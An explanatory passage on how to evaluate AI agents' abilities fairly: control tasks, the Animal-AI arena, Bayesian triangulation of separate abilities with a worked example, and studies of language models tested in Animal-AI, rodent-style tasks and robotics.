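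The usual remedy is a control task, which keeps the other demands of a test but doesn't require the ability being tested. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall and an agent fails to fetch it. The table lists some possible causes and a task that would check each one.

| Possible cause | Control task |
|---|---|
| The agent does not see the ball | Ask where the ball is while it is in view |
| It cannot steer precisely | Have it walk to a visible ball |
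| It misunderstood the goal | Offer a reward and a harmful object, both in view |
| It cannot write a valid command | Tell it exactly which movement to make |

An agent that passes all four tests and still ignores the hidden ball probably has a problem with hidden objects. If it fails to reach even a visible ball, its failure with the hidden one doesn't show whether it has that problem.

Animal-AI is a simulated arena built for this kind of comparison. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes the arena as a square 40 units wide, where a ball-shaped agent collects rewards among ramps, walls, tunnels and movable boxes. An experimenter can freeze the agent while a reward drops out of sight behind a wall, then release it and see where it looks for the reward. The main collection has 900 tasks in ten levels. The first level only requires the agent to reach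 food, the third adds obstacles, the eighth tests memory for hidden objects, and the tenth requires tools.

### Inferring separate abilities

Few tasks depend on a single ability, so researchers need a way to combine results. In a hypothetical example, an agent may have either, both or neither of two abilities, moving well and keeping track of a hidden ball. Before any test, each ability has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the other. An agent with an ability passes the matching part of a task 90% of the time, and an agent without it passes 20%.

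In the first of three tasks, "walk", the agent goes to a visible ball. In "name", a ball rolls behind one of five screens and the agent only has to give that screen's number. In "fetch", the agent has to go to the correct screen, which takes both abilities, so the chances of success multiply. An agent that succeeds at each ability 90% of the time passes "fetch" 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time.

If we know only that the agent failed "fetch", the chance that it has each ability falls from 50% to 36%, and we can't tell which one is missing. Now suppose it also passed "walk" and failed "name". The last column gives the product of the chances of the three results.

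| Abilities | Pass "walk" | Fail "name" | Fail "fetch" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| Moving only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.590 |
| Tracking only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.016 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.154 |

Dividing each entry by the column's total gives the updated probabilities. The probability that the agent can move well is now 78%, and the probability that it can track the ball is 4%. If it had failed "walk" and passed "name" instead, these two probabilities would be swapped, even though it failed "fetch" in both cases.

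*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to 68 agents from an Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple tasks. Its model treats abilities as matters of degree. An agent's chance of success depends on how far its sight exceeds what the reward's size demands and how far its navigation exceeds what the reward's distance demands. The model multiplies the two results and allows for random failures and a preference for turning left or right.

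One agent passed 54% of the tasks and failed mainly when the reward was small, far away or behind it, so the model explained the agent's failures well. Another passed 36% in a pattern that was only weakly related to difficulty, and the model assigned it low abilities and more random error. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the method predicted results on unseen tasks better than their overall pass rates did.

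Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers ran a second test. One team invented 30 imaginary agents and generated their results on tests of object permanence. Another team, which did not know how the agents worked, described them from the results. Its descriptions were correct about 75% of the time, and it did especially well with agents that understood hidden objects but had one specific weakness, such as trouble with ramps.

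The method failed to identify the agents that Burden and colleagues call fraudsters. These agents followed rules such as going to the place where the reward was last visible, which looks like object permanence in many tasks. Statistical analysis cannot distinguish such a rule from object permanence if both produce the same behaviour in every task. A task in which a reward ball rolls into one end of a tunnel and stops near the other would distinguish them, because the rule would send the agent to the end where the ball entered. The method can therefore help to explain a failure, but interpreting a success still requires the kinds of altered test that expose shortcuts.

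### Language models as agents

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Animal-AI. Each model played 40 tasks, four from every level, three times. The models wrote short commands to move a number of steps or turn a number of degrees, and received one picture after each command or series of commands. The researchers compared them with 59 children aged six to ten and with the ten best agents from the competition.

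The models completed some tasks in the first two levels, occasionally succeeded in a few others and scored close to zero on most of the harder ones. The children did better at every level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no clear difference in the first three levels.

Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack the physical common sense of children, but they also point to other causes of the low scores. A model that turned by 180° never saw a reward it passed on the way. Models often lined up almost correctly with a reward, missed it and had to turn back. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, whereas the children had only a time limit and could learn from one task to the next. Since the models had trouble even with food in plain view, their low scores on tasks with hidden objects and tools are weak evidence about whether they can reason about hidden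 objects or use tools.

Newer studies in other environments confirm how much the controls matter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rodent Behavioral Neuroscience Paradigms*, Bugaud (2026) gave open models text versions of laboratory tasks for rodents. The same model scored from 20% to 57% depending only on the interface settings. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as results for the model and interface together.

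In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic and other companies on simulated and real robots. One task, new to all the models, was to keep a ball in the air with a pair of pinball flippers. All the models did poorly when they chose every movement themselves. GPT-5.4 was also relatively weak at writing a program to control the flippers, but it was the only model that consistently trained a good policy by reinforcement learning. That success shows skill at setting up training, but it is weaker evidence about whether GPT-5.4 itself can predict a bounce, because the trained policy controlled the flippers.

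Berman and colleagues removed some other causes of failure. They paused the simulator while a model generated its response, since controlling a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second and the models could produce fewer than one. In one navigation task, they replaced the camera with a map and asked for the whole route in advance, to test planning without vision. With a robotic arm, they recorded whether the model reached, touched and grasped the object. The best model completed 5.5% of these arm tasks, but the newer models generally got further before failing, which a pass rate near zero would not show.

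An agent may also fail because it never tries the action that would teach it what it needs to know. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 failed the hard tasks in BuilderBench, a benchmark that requires exploration and creativity. It proposes that the agents fail because they explore too little, both in the physical world and in their reasoning. A useful control would give an agent the results of well-chosen experiments before it attempts the task. If the agent then succeeded, its main problem would have been finding the evidence. If it still failed, poor exploration could not be the whole explanation.
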